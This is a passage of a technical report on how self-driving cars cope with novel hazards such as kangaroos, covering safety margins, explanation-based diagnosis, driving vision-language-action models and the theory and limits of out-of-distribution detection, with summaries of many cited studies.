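Dietterich describes the standard way to design a safety-critical system. Engineers define the task and the operational design domain, list the known hazards and put a margin of safety around each one. They then find the best way to do the task while respecting those margins. The weakness is that a hazard missing from the list gets no margin.

Optimisation can make this worse. Dietterich cites Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who argue that engineered systems become "robust yet fragile" because optimising for cost or weight pushes a design close to the limits of what works. Suppose a company lets its cars travel at 110 km/h because they can detect obstacles at 100 m and stop in 82 m. If an unexpected spill cuts braking from 7 to 4 m/s², they need 132 m to stop. A low enough speed limit would have left room to stop even if the company had never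 considered spills.

Waymo's first restrictions show the same weakness. They followed incidents at planned closures in Phoenix, but a month later seven cars entered a closed lane in the Bay Area. Koopman concludes that such restrictions are "hard to pull off in practice", because unexpected situations keep arising.

Defenders of the third view can reply that a company doesn't have to wait for a crash to learn about a hazard. If one in 50 encounters with the hazard ends in a collision, a fleet will on average have 49 near misses before the first crash. The simplest near misses to detect are breaches of a known margin, such as when a car passes 1.5 m from a pedestrian but is required to stay 2 m away.

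Dietterich adds counterfactual near misses, which such a rule does not detect. For example, a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car records a gap of more than 2 m and no problem, though it might have hit the pedestrian if they had kept walking. Software could check for this routinely by extending each person's path from just before the evasive move and calculating the smallest gap to the car. Once engineers understand a new hazard, they can define a margin for it and retrain the controller, though they may first have to add a sensor.

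The method depends on a forecast of what the other party would have done, which is least reliable for unfamiliar things. A kangaroo that swerves away from a car may be escaping or just hopping as usual. The car's records must also show that the animal was there. If they list only classified objects, an animal that the classifier missed won't appear. A recording of occupied space would still include it, so measuring distance without labeling objects helps the company learn as well as helping the car brake.

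However, a fleet can't learn from near misses if its first encounter with a kind of object is a collision. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds of surprise, most kinds have not appeared even once after 100 million miles, so they have produced no near misses. The car's only protections against them are those that don't depend on a list of known objects, such as a measured range and a speed low enough to stop within it.

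## The fourth view: classifiers lack an explanation of what is new

A lidar can show that something is 20 m ahead without a classifier, but to pass it safely, a driver also needs some idea of what it will do. A mattress will stay put, while a kangaroo may leap back across the lane, and the label "unknown" fits both. Uber's software could use the label "other" before the fatal crash in 2018, but the label didn't usefully predict what an object would do.

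On the fourth view, even a correct label isn't enough. Training a classifier to name every kangaroo would not fix the camera's distance error, because nothing in the software connects the name with feet leaving the ground. Developers could write a special rule for kangaroos, but they would be supplying the understanding themselves, and would have to do so again for the next unfamiliar thing. On this view, the software lacks an explanation of what the unfamiliar thing is, why the known categories fail for it and what it will do.

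### Prediction and explanation

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes pattern recognition from model-building as approaches to learning. In pattern recognition, a learner finds features shared by examples with the same label. In model-building, the learner works out what produces the things it observes, and can then imagine cases it has never met. The paper's example is an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, rather like Dietterich's Onewheel. An adult who sees one picture of it can pick out others of the same kind, identify its parts and sketch new versions. The image classifiers of the time learned only to name such an object, from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures per category.

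Some of this ability appears by about two months, when infants already expect objects to hold together, keep existing and move along smooth paths. They use these expectations to separate objects before they use colour or texture. Lake and colleagues note that these expectations also let infants discount physically implausible movements.

A car's software could apply the same principles to the hopping kangaroo. If the camera's distances were right, the animal would run away from the car at about 205 km/h, then turn round and run towards it at nearly 70 km/h, all within one hop. No large animal can do that, so the distances must be wrong. Software with a rough model of how animals can move could detect this error even if it had no earlier data on kangaroos.

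Lake and colleagues make a claim about human learning. They say engineers can build useful AI without imitating people, and they take no position on whether the principles should be built in or learned.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader claim about knowledge. In the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of calendars, all for years beginning with "19". The change to "20" was no surprise, because Deutsch knew how calendars work. Someone who only extended the pattern would have predicted another "19". The same explanation also predicts a gap of 17,000 years before "19" returns, although nobody has ever observed such a gap.

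In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that a good explanation is "hard to vary", meaning that changing any of its details would spoil it. "It is a strange animal, so its distance looks odd" would fit any camera reading. "Its feet are off the ground" is much more specific, because it determines the size of the error for a given hop and implies that the error vanishes on landing.

### What makes something novel

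Software can't begin to explain a novelty that it has filed under a familiar name. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty in a way that makes this problem precise. They separate the state of the world from what the sensors deliver, and both of these from the internal state that an agent (the software that acts) assigns to the input. A function D measures how much two world states differ for the task at hand. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

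min D(w, w′) > δ

where the minimum runs over every state w in the agent's past experience and δ is a threshold. An observation novelty passes the same kind of test, but with the comparison made through the sensors. An agent novelty is an input that the agent can't match to any known state, or that it assigns to a state reserved for novelties.

By these definitions, a kangaroo that a classifier labels "deer" is a world novelty and an observation novelty, but it isn't an agent novelty. Boult and colleagues call this ignored novelty. If the animal is so far away that the camera can't distinguish it from a deer, the novelty is imperceptible. Boult and colleagues also measure regret, which is how much worse an action turned out than the best available one. A kangaroo asleep in a paddock may be new to the car, but ignoring it causes no regret.

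These definitions cover when something is new and whether it matters, but not what caused the difference. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an environment by its space, the things in it, the processes that change them and the constraints on what can happen, and treats the cause of novelty as a change to one of these. A new species is a change to the things in the environment, and one of Langley's examples of a changed process is "allowing jumping actions".

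Langley also hypothesizes that agents will recover more easily from new categories than from new processes. If so, they would have more trouble adapting to the kangaroo's hop than to the unfamiliar species. Volvo had kangaroo footage and still didn't solve the problem, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but one case isn't enough to settle it.

Researchers disagree about whether novelty depends on the observer. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines it as a difference between two environments, regardless of who is looking. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, treat it as relative to an agent's knowledge. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA defined novelties as situations that violate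 an agent's assumptions about the world. The agent-relative definitions suit the fourth view better, because what needs explaining depends on what the system already knows. The same kangaroo would be new to a Swedish car's perception system but familiar to an Australian car's.

### What an explanation of the kangaroo would contain

Each of these works supplies part of what a car would need. The table combines them.

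| Content | For the kangaroo | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One coherent object is there | Head, legs and tail move together and persist between frames | Lake and colleagues |
| Which expectations it breaks | Objects on the road keep touching it | Langley; *NovPhy* |
| Which known properties it keeps | It is an animal, moves itself and is heavy | Liu, Robertson and colleagues; weight is an inference |
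| What produces the difference | It hops, so its feet leave the ground | Lake and colleagues; Langley |
| What it may do next, and how surely | It will land within about 0.6 seconds; its next direction is uncertain | Lake and colleagues |
| Which readings or rules become unreliable | The camera's distance is wrong in mid-hop | Langley for sensors; the ground rule is an inference |
| What would show the account wrong | The distance error persists after landing | Inference, following Deutsch |
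| How later behaviour should change | Trust the range sensor during hops and leave more room | Langley; Dietterich |

This report draws the answers in the middle column from the kangaroo case, along with the requirement that one explanation contain all eight items. None of the works includes that full requirement.

Leaving out any item would cause trouble on the road. Software that doesn't treat the kangaroo as one object may lose track of it when it changes shape between sitting and hopping. If the software doesn't register a broken expectation, nothing will prompt it to search for an explanation. If it discards the properties the kangaroo shares with other animals, it loses the knowledge that animals can bolt and that hitting a heavy one is dangerous.

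The forecast depends on the cause. Gravity fixes roughly when a hopping animal will land, but its next direction depends on the animal, so the car should be much more confident about the landing time than the direction. The cause also identifies which reading to distrust. Without a way to discover that the explanation is wrong, the car might keep attributing errors from a faulty camera to hopping. And if the explanation didn't change later behaviour, the car would have to solve the same problem again at every hop.

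### From a strange reading to a cause

Langley divides the work into four parts. A performance part carries out the task, such as driving. A monitoring part compares observations with expectations. A diagnostic part proposes causes for any mismatch and chooses between them. A repair part then changes the knowledge responsible. If an underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, for example, the cause might be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and each calls for a different repair.

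The hop in the earlier table shows how diagnosis could work. Suppose the car has a lidar as well as a camera. At the table's five moments, the lidar gives the true distances, which fall steadily, while the camera's estimates rise and then drop sharply. The software then tests three possible causes of the mismatch.

| Possible cause | What follows from it | Comparison with the readings |
|---|---|---|
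| The animal ran away and came back | The lidar distance should also rise | It falls throughout |
| The camera overestimates every distance by the same percentage | The best fit is 24% | The fit is off by 4.2 m on average |
| The feet left the ground | The feet were 0, 0.375, 0.5, 0.375 and 0 m up | It fits all five readings |

The time in the air is also consistent with hopping. An object that leaves the ground and falls back after T seconds rises to a height of gT²/8, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a hop of 0.64 seconds, this gives 0.5 m, the same as the height calculated from the two sensors. If the flight had lasted two seconds, the object would have had to rise 4.9 m, and the software should reject hopping as the cause.

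The fit is perfect because the example's readings come from an idealised hop. Real readings contain noise, and a kangaroo folds its legs in the air. An agent could also gather more evidence. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) gives the example of moving to get a better view.

In Liu, Robertson and colleagues' framework, diagnosis produces a pair (c, r), where c characterises the novelty and r is the response to it. A self-driving car might establish only that an object is moving and in which direction, and wait for it to leave the road. If the object resembles a pig, the car might respond as it would to a pig. If the car can't characterise the object at all, it slows down as soon as possible by default.

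They also describe how a bad explanation could form. A car encounters a shiny black patch, learns from a passenger that it is tar, and drives over many such patches safely before slipping on one. It then has to determine whether tar is more dangerous than it had learned or whether this patch was different, and it may overreact by slowing down for every shiny surface.

### Diagnosis and repair

Dietterich lists "novelty diagnosis and repair" among the ways AI could help an organisation stay safe, and sorts the cases by difficulty. If a novel category caused the problem, developers can easily fix it by collecting examples and retraining the classifier. If a controller failed and caused a near miss, they can generate more training examples of that situation.

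Other problems are harder to fix. When something blocks a sensor's view in a new way, developers may have to add a different sensor or improve the system's estimate of its own uncertainty so that it drives more cautiously. When a hazard is new, they must first work out the conditions in which it occurs, and may then have to define new state variables, the quantities that the software tracks.

Correcting the system's name for the kangaroo is easy, but correcting its distance estimate is hard because that requires a new state variable, the height of the animal's feet. Dietterich's scheme covers the failure's cause, its conditions and its repair, so it overlaps with much of the eight-item list. It covers less fully which familiar properties the new thing keeps and what observation would refute the diagnosis.

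Researchers have built systems that do some of this automatically, mostly in games and simulations. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents HYDRA, which plans with an explicit model of its environment. When conditions change, HYDRA searches for a change to its model that lets it perform well again. The team tested it on a pole-balancing task, a game like Angry Birds and a Minecraft task. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Soni and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that a third party tested on altered versions of Monopoly. The agent detected and adapted to a high proportion of the changes, including new rules.

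The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) learns rules that predict the result of each action. It starts relearning when a rule fails twice in a row. That works in a simple game, where a correct rule hardly ever fails, but road sensors are noisier. If a correct rule failed 5 per cent of the time by chance, and a car checked it 30 times a second, two failures in a row would occur about every 14 seconds.

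The best-known figures for learning by explanation come from an experiment on handwritten characters that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in *Science* in 2015. Their program, Bayesian Program Learning, represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes that could have produced it. The program saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 13.5 per cent for a standard image network. It could also draw new examples of the character. Neural networks designed to learn from single examples have since narrowed the gap.

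However, the program had a great advantage because its designers already knew that people make characters from pen strokes. HYDRA's designers likewise decided what kinds of change it could consider. Boult and colleagues argue that any fixed set of possible changes describes a closed world, so a theory of novelty built from one must be incomplete. If a car's software allows for sensor faults and fast-moving animals but not for objects leaving the ground, it cannot identify hopping as the cause of what it detects.

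The opposite danger is that a learner has too many possibilities to search. Langley, in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argues that a learner needs built-in assumptions to narrow its search, and that general-purpose designs supply too few. For a car, built-in knowledge of basic mechanics would be a good compromise. Software that represents height and gravity can construct the idea of hopping from them, so it doesn't need "hopping" on its list. It still couldn't find the right explanation if the cause involved something it couldn't represent.

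### Driving models that reason in words

The newest driving models produce something resembling an explanation. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and outputs a path for the car. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes these models as especially promising for rare and ambiguous scenes because of their broad knowledge of the world. A model trained on text about kangaroos might use that knowledge on the road even if its driving data contains no kangaroos.

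NVIDIA describes one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its training examples link each driving decision to something visible in the scene and avoid vague advice to be careful. On difficult cases, its planned paths were up to 12 per cent more accurate than those of a version that didn't write reasons. In simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 3 m.

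A model may describe a scene well and still fail to choose a suitable action. In *SteerVLA* (2026), a general-purpose model gave a roughly correct description of a construction site blocking a lane but struggled to decide what the car should do next. SteerVLA, a model built for driving, produced an instruction to go round the site. Better training data may help. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) provides recordings of rare driving scenes, labelled with the objects that should affect the decision and the reasoning behind it.

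Even when the words are right, the car may not be acting on them. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text that driving models had written. In some tests they replaced the stated decision with a different one, such as "nudge right" in place of "nudge left", and in others they deleted the text. The model then planned a path from the edited text, and they measured how far, on average, the new path was from the original. To allow for the effect of wording alone, they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

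| Model | Decision changed | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

The stated decision had some effect, but even in Alpamayo-1.5 it was only about a fifth as large as that of the cameras. Removing AutoVLA's text changed its path more than altering the text's meaning did. In a fourth model, ORION, which the team tested on other scenes, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

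Manalu and colleagues also removed from the images an object that a model had named as a reason for its action. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the models' reasons did depend on the picture. But the new path didn't always match the new text.

The researchers also checked whether each unedited path ended on the side that the text had named. AutoVLA's did in 66 of 74 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155, about what chance would give. Alpamayo's result probably overstates the mismatch between its text and its paths, because it often describes small nudges within a lane. A bend in the road can easily move the car further sideways than a nudge does, so a car that nudges right may still end up further left.

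Some evidence suggests that training can strengthen the link between the stated decision and the path. The released Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitating examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs. When the researchers negated the stated decision, the path moved by 3 per cent of the camera effect in Alpamayo-R1 and 18 per cent in Alpamayo-1.5.

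*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models understand causes. It sorts the things in a scene by their effect on the car. At a junction, a green light is active because it is why the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant because they have no effect now but could step out, and a parked car off to the side is a distractor. A kangaroo grazing on the verge would be dormant.

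The test has 7,285 questions, and guessing would get 45.8 per cent of them right. The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6 per cent, and four scored below 40 per cent. Cosmos-Reason-2 isn't specifically a driving model. Alpamayo-1.5, which is built on a model from the same family, scored 36.9 per cent. Some of the low scores may reflect formatting, because answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. When Chembu and colleagues graded the models' written reasoning, every model was weakest at recognising what an outcome depends on, which a car would need to do to anticipate the kangaroo on the verge.

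Models that answered more questions correctly didn't plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between question accuracy and path error was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. The test also used scenes from ordinary driving in Boston and Singapore, so it doesn't directly measure how models handle a kangaroo, though models that confuse causes in ordinary scenes are unlikely to do better with one.

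Defenders of the fourth view can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be in words. In the hopping example, the explanation is the height of the feet, a number the software uses to correct the distance. Changing that number changes the distance and therefore the braking, whereas changing a sentence written alongside the planned path might not affect the braking.

### Braking before explaining

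A more basic objection is that people, like the driver who brakes for a dark shape at night, don't wait for an explanation before acting. The diagnosis above used readings from a whole hop, which took 0.64 seconds, and the car travelled almost 20 m during the hop. When the car had identified the cause, the kangaroo was 10 m away and the car could no longer stop in time.

Lake and colleagues accept that people often respond quickly without reasoning through a model. They suggest that people combine fast pattern recognition with slower model-building, and that the fast process can learn to predict the slow one's conclusions. A car could similarly slow down by default, as Liu, Robertson and colleagues propose, and then use its explanation of the object to decide what to do next. Once it has inferred that the object is a hopping animal, it might stay slow in case others follow. It could also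 correct its distance estimate from the start of the next hop.

This reply is convincing, but it concedes part of the view. If a default response handles the first second, a car can act safely around some things it can't explain. The explanation then matters most in the seconds that follow and in later encounters.

### When good prediction is enough

A network trained on enough video of kangaroos might predict their hops accurately without explicitly representing feet or gravity, which raises the question of what an explanation would add.

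In some cases, an explanation of what is new adds nothing. Boult and colleagues studied a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right. Their agent predicted the result of each push from a model of the physics. When they gave the model the wrong gravity or pole length, the agent balanced the pole just as well across a reasonable range of values. But a sideways force missing from the model made the agent perform worse, because the force changed which push was correct. An explanation helps when it changes the best action, as it does for the kangaroo, since braking depends on distance.

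The difference between prediction and explanation should appear when conditions change. Suppose a network is trained in cars with cameras 1.4 m above the road, where a kangaroo at the top of its hop looks 56 per cent too far away, and it learns to correct for that error. If developers then install it in a truck with a camera at 2.5 m, a kangaroo 20 m away at the top of its hop will look 25 m away, and the network will correct that to 16 m. Software that accounts for the heights of the camera and the kangaroo's feet would get 20 m in both vehicles.

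A defender of prediction would answer that the network should train on trucks as well. With enough variety, it might learn how the error depends on both heights, which would amount to learning the explanation. Lake and colleagues allow for this, since they think a neural network could hold physical knowledge implicitly. In 2016 they proposed testing for such knowledge by training a network on balls bouncing in a box, then changing the number of balls, their shapes and the tilt of the box. The equivalent for a car would be to train its network on kangaroos and test it, without retraining, on a wallaby with a lower hop and a deer leaping a fence. If it judged those distances correctly, it would be hard to say what understanding it still lacked.

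## Can features learned for known classes reveal a new one?

A novelty score can separate a kangaroo from a deer only if the network's features differ between the two animals. The first view assumes that a network trained on deer, cyclists and pedestrians will have such features, while the second predicts that it often won't.

*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that features learned for known classes can reveal a new one. Telling K classes apart takes only log₂ K bits per image, rounded up. Three classes, such as deer, cyclist and pedestrian, need two bits, and 80 classes need seven. A classifier that discarded everything else would have no information left for detecting a new class. Real networks keep more than the minimum, but the extra information may not include what a novelty score needs.

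### Why novel images are not outliers

A new category can be easy to find with hand-picked measurements. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives the example of a well-known table of iris measurements. Someone who had measured only two of the three species would notice the third at once, because its much shorter petals make it an outlier, far from all the earlier points.

Outlier detection works much less well on features that a network has learned. In a test that Dietterich credits to Garrepalli, a network learned 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and the other 20 served as novel classes.

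| Novelty score | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | Fit to the best class | 72% |
| Largest softmax | Lead of the best class over the others | 67% |
| Isolation forest | How few random cuts separate the image's features from the rest | 51% |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the image's neighbourhood is, compared with its neighbours' | 44% |

The last two scores are outlier measures, and neither did better than chance. The local outlier factor tended to rate familiar images as slightly more unusual than novel ones.

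Dietterich and Guyer found a likely reason why learned features can fail to reveal a new class. They trained a network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and mapped the features of images from all ten. Training had pulled the six known classes away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters. Most images from the other four classes stayed near the centre, and some landed inside the clusters. A method that searches for isolated points will overlook images in either place.

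A two-dimensional map of 384 features distorts distances, but counting the active features supports the same conclusion. On average, about ten features exceeded a value of 1 for an image from a known class, compared with about six for a novel image. Novel images are near the centre because they activate fewer features.

### The familiarity hypothesis

From results like these, Dietterich and Guyer propose that the largest logit indicates novelty mainly through the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. According to Dietterich, a network never trained on elephants flags an elephant as new because the animal's head fails to activate the features the network already has, not because of the trunk and tusks.

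The missing features might have come from the background instead of the object. To check, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs in which people had outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas, as novel classes. They blurred only the objects in images of known classes and recorded which features changed.

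A feature is a presence feature if blurring the object lowers the feature's activation, and an absence feature if blurring raises it. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for a given class, which makes four types. For the novel image with the lowest top logit, the table shows how far each type pulled that logit below the average for known images of the same class.

| Type of feature | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Reduction in the logit |
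|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.05 |

Positive presence features, such as antlers for a deer, account for 83 per cent of the reduction. This image is a favourable case because it had the strongest novelty signal, but the same features explained nearly all the variation in the score across 857 novel images. But in the images whose novelty was hardest to detect, the novel object activated familiar features more strongly than a typical known object did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confidently mistaking new categories for similar known ones.

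The hypothesis also predicts that the largest logit will detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. This is because each logit uses the features that matter for its own class, while the Mahalanobis distance weighs features the same way for every class. On five sets of known and novel classes, the largest logit did better by 18 to 36 percentage points. This is weaker support than the blurring test provides, because other researchers had already reported poor results for the Mahalanobis distance.

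Part of the hypothesis is true almost by construction, because a logit is a weighted sum of features learned for known classes and can reflect little else. The features may still contain evidence of novelty that the logits don't reflect.

### An elephant with wings and a deer behind a hedge

We should expect a score that measures familiarity to wrongly accept a familiar object with something strange added, and to wrongly reject a familiar object that is partly hidden.

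Suppose each animal on the list has four features, for its head, neck, body and legs, and each one adds 1.5 to that animal's logit. Wings subtract 1 from the elephant logit. The threshold is 4.5, as in the earlier example.

| Image | From familiar features | From wings | Largest logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole deer | 6 | 0 | 6 | Accept |
| Half-hidden deer | 3 | 0 | 3 | Reject as new |
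| Kangaroo | 3 | 0 | 3 | Reject as new |
| Elephant with wings | 6 | −1 | 5 | Accept as an elephant |

The half-hidden deer and the kangaroo get the same score, so any threshold low enough to accept the deer would accept the kangaroo too.

The winged elephant is Dietterich's hypothetical example. Dietterich expects an elephant classifier to ignore the wings entirely, so subtracting 1 for them would overstate their effect. A similar case on the road would be a van with a long pole sticking out behind it. The label "van" would be correct, but a car that assumed the van had the usual shape could hit the pole.

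Dietterich and Guyer tested the second error by blurring known objects, as an extreme form of hiding them. The AUROC for separating known objects from novel ones fell from 67.1 per cent when the known objects were sharp to 54.0 per cent, little better than guessing, when they were blurred. Hedges and parked cars often hide parts of animals and people, so a car that used this score would raise many false alarms.

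A familiar object can also keep a system from noticing a new one in the same image. If a photograph shows a car beside a kangaroo, the car activates many familiar features, so the image gets a high familiarity score. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also predicted that someone could disguise a novel object by altering the image slightly. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that familiarity scores are easy to raise.

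### Counting a fifth leg

Large pretrained models were trained on far more data than these small classifiers, so they might detect an added part. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed a test similar to the winged elephant. They chose 23 birds and 68 mammals, generated a picture of each with one extra leg, and made every picture in three sizes, for 273 images in total. They asked vision-language models to count the legs, and hypothesized that the models would rely on what they had learned about the animal instead of the picture.

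A workshop version summarizes the result in its subtitle, "Counting legs of an animal is surprisingly hard". *CounterCount* (2026) also examines how prior knowledge biases these models when they count an object's attributes.

A wrong count doesn't prove that the image network lacks a feature for the fifth leg. The network may register the leg while the rest of the model still outputs "four" because that is the usual number. This is quite possible, since Zou and Marttinen found that a model could give the wrong depth order even when its internal representations contained the right one.

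A correct count would not be enough evidence either, because the question mentions the legs, while a car's perception system gets no hint about which part of an unfamiliar object to examine. A closer test would be to show a model ordinary and altered animals without mentioning legs and check whether its novelty score separates them.

### Do the features fall short, or the score?

When a score misses a novel object, the features may lack the necessary information, or the score may fail to use it. Garrepalli proposed distinguishing these cases by training a second classifier on labelled examples of both known and novel images, using only the original network's features. Garrepalli calls this classifier an oracle because it learns from novel examples that a real system wouldn't have. If the oracle succeeds, the features contain the information and the score needs improving. If it fails, the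 features probably need improving. Garrepalli tested several leading methods and concluded that both the features and the scores needed improving.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used such oracles to argue more broadly that detection scores don't measure what developers want to know, which is whether an image comes from a different distribution from the training data. A feature-based score measures whether the image's features are unusual, and a logit-based score measures whether the network's choice among the known classes is uncertain. Li and colleagues argue that no small change to the scores will fix this mismatch.

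In their simplest case, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 per cent accuracy on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', because training had not required features that separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent.

Logit-based scores can mistake familiar images for novel ones and novel images for familiar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several listed objects at once, so a network has low confidence in any single label. Logit-based scores separated these familiar images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. Networks also label some novel images with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, and on average more than 60 per cent of novel images also passed.

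Larger networks do better. But when Li and colleagues tested a version of DINOv2, an image network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult set of novel classes was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their oracle could use only a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

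The best practical scores did worse than the oracle, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average on four ImageNet networks by restricting it to the directions in feature space that best exposed a particular set of novel images. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so developers would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing the directions.

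The usual remedies have the same weakness. Bisgin and colleagues found that an extra class for unwanted images works best on things developers foresaw. In Li and colleagues' test, an extra class trained on cups and skyscrapers caught bottles and cans but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known class of porcupines. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images improved detection in most tests, but it reduced accuracy on known classes in altered conditions by more than 10 per cent. A car trained this way might be better at rejecting kangaroos but worse at recognising a cyclist in fog.

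### When detection can be learned

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input is novel. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

and the training data contain information only about the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single feature. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one detector has a perfect model of the familiar data, so it treats values far from 0 in either direction as novel. Another simply treats larger values as more novel.

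| Detector | Novel values centred on 2 | Novel values centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Larger is more novel | 92.1% | 7.9% |

The cruder detector has the better AUROC in the first column but a very low one in the second, and the familiar data don't indicate which column applies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved more generally, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about the novel inputs.

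Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as you like to the best possible error as the data grow, whatever novel inputs the assumptions allow. Let R_in be a classifier's error on familiar inputs, R_out its error on novel ones and α the share of inputs that are novel. Learning requires that, for every α,

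min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

In other words, one classifier must do as well on both kinds of input as the best specialist does on each.

The condition fails if familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a tenth of the deer and a tenth of the kangaroos look identical to the system. One classifier can get every deer right by accepting these lookalikes as deer, and another can get every kangaroo right by rejecting them, so the right-hand side is zero. No single classifier can do both, so the left-hand side is above zero. The best way to classify the lookalikes depends on how common kangaroos are, which the system can't learn from more pictures of deer.

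Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn even when no input could be both familiar and novel. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and novel inputs.

This problem is solved if every novel input is guaranteed to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a novel input, and it will wrongly reject fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if the familiar inputs all fit within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

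A deer and a kangaroo look different in any clear photograph, but a network may still give them nearly the same features, as Li and colleagues' network did with dogs and cats. Training therefore helps determine whether a detector can separate new classes from known ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. A kangaroo photographed by the same camera on a similar road differs from the familiar images only in content, so it does not meet this condition.

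### A guarantee that uses data from the new place

Wald and Saria, in *Birds of an Odd Feather* (2023), obtain a stronger guarantee by giving the learner more information. The learner gets data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one, which contains both known and novel categories. They choose the detector that flags as much of the new data as possible while flagging no more than a small share β of the old data.

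Suppose a company has footage from Sweden and unlabelled footage from Australia. A detector that flags kangaroos will flag many Australian animals and almost no Swedish ones, so it scores well under the rule. This guarantee allows the mix of familiar objects to differ between the two places, unlike the one from Liu and colleagues described earlier.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Wald and Saria call the scarcity of unicorns. Known things that are rare in the old data must also be rare in the new data. If cyclists towing trailers made up 0.1 per cent of the Swedish objects but 5 per cent of the Australian ones, the detector might flag them along with the kangaroos. Let ε be a limit on how much such rare events can change in frequency, and β* the share of old data that the best available detector would flag. With high probability, and with β set slightly above β* to allow for limited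 data,

error ≤ best available error + 4ε + 2(β − β*) + sampling terms

where the sampling terms shrink as both collections grow. In tests on hospital records and cell data, the method had the highest AUROC of three in 12 of 15 runs and 6 of 8 runs. When the familiar data did not shift, it had no advantage.

The first term on the right, the best available error, depends on the features. If no available detector can separate kangaroos from deer, this error is large and the bound guarantees little. The method also needs footage in which the new animal already appears, so it could help a company discover kangaroos in its recordings but could not protect the first car to encounter one.

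### How strong is the wrong-questions charge?

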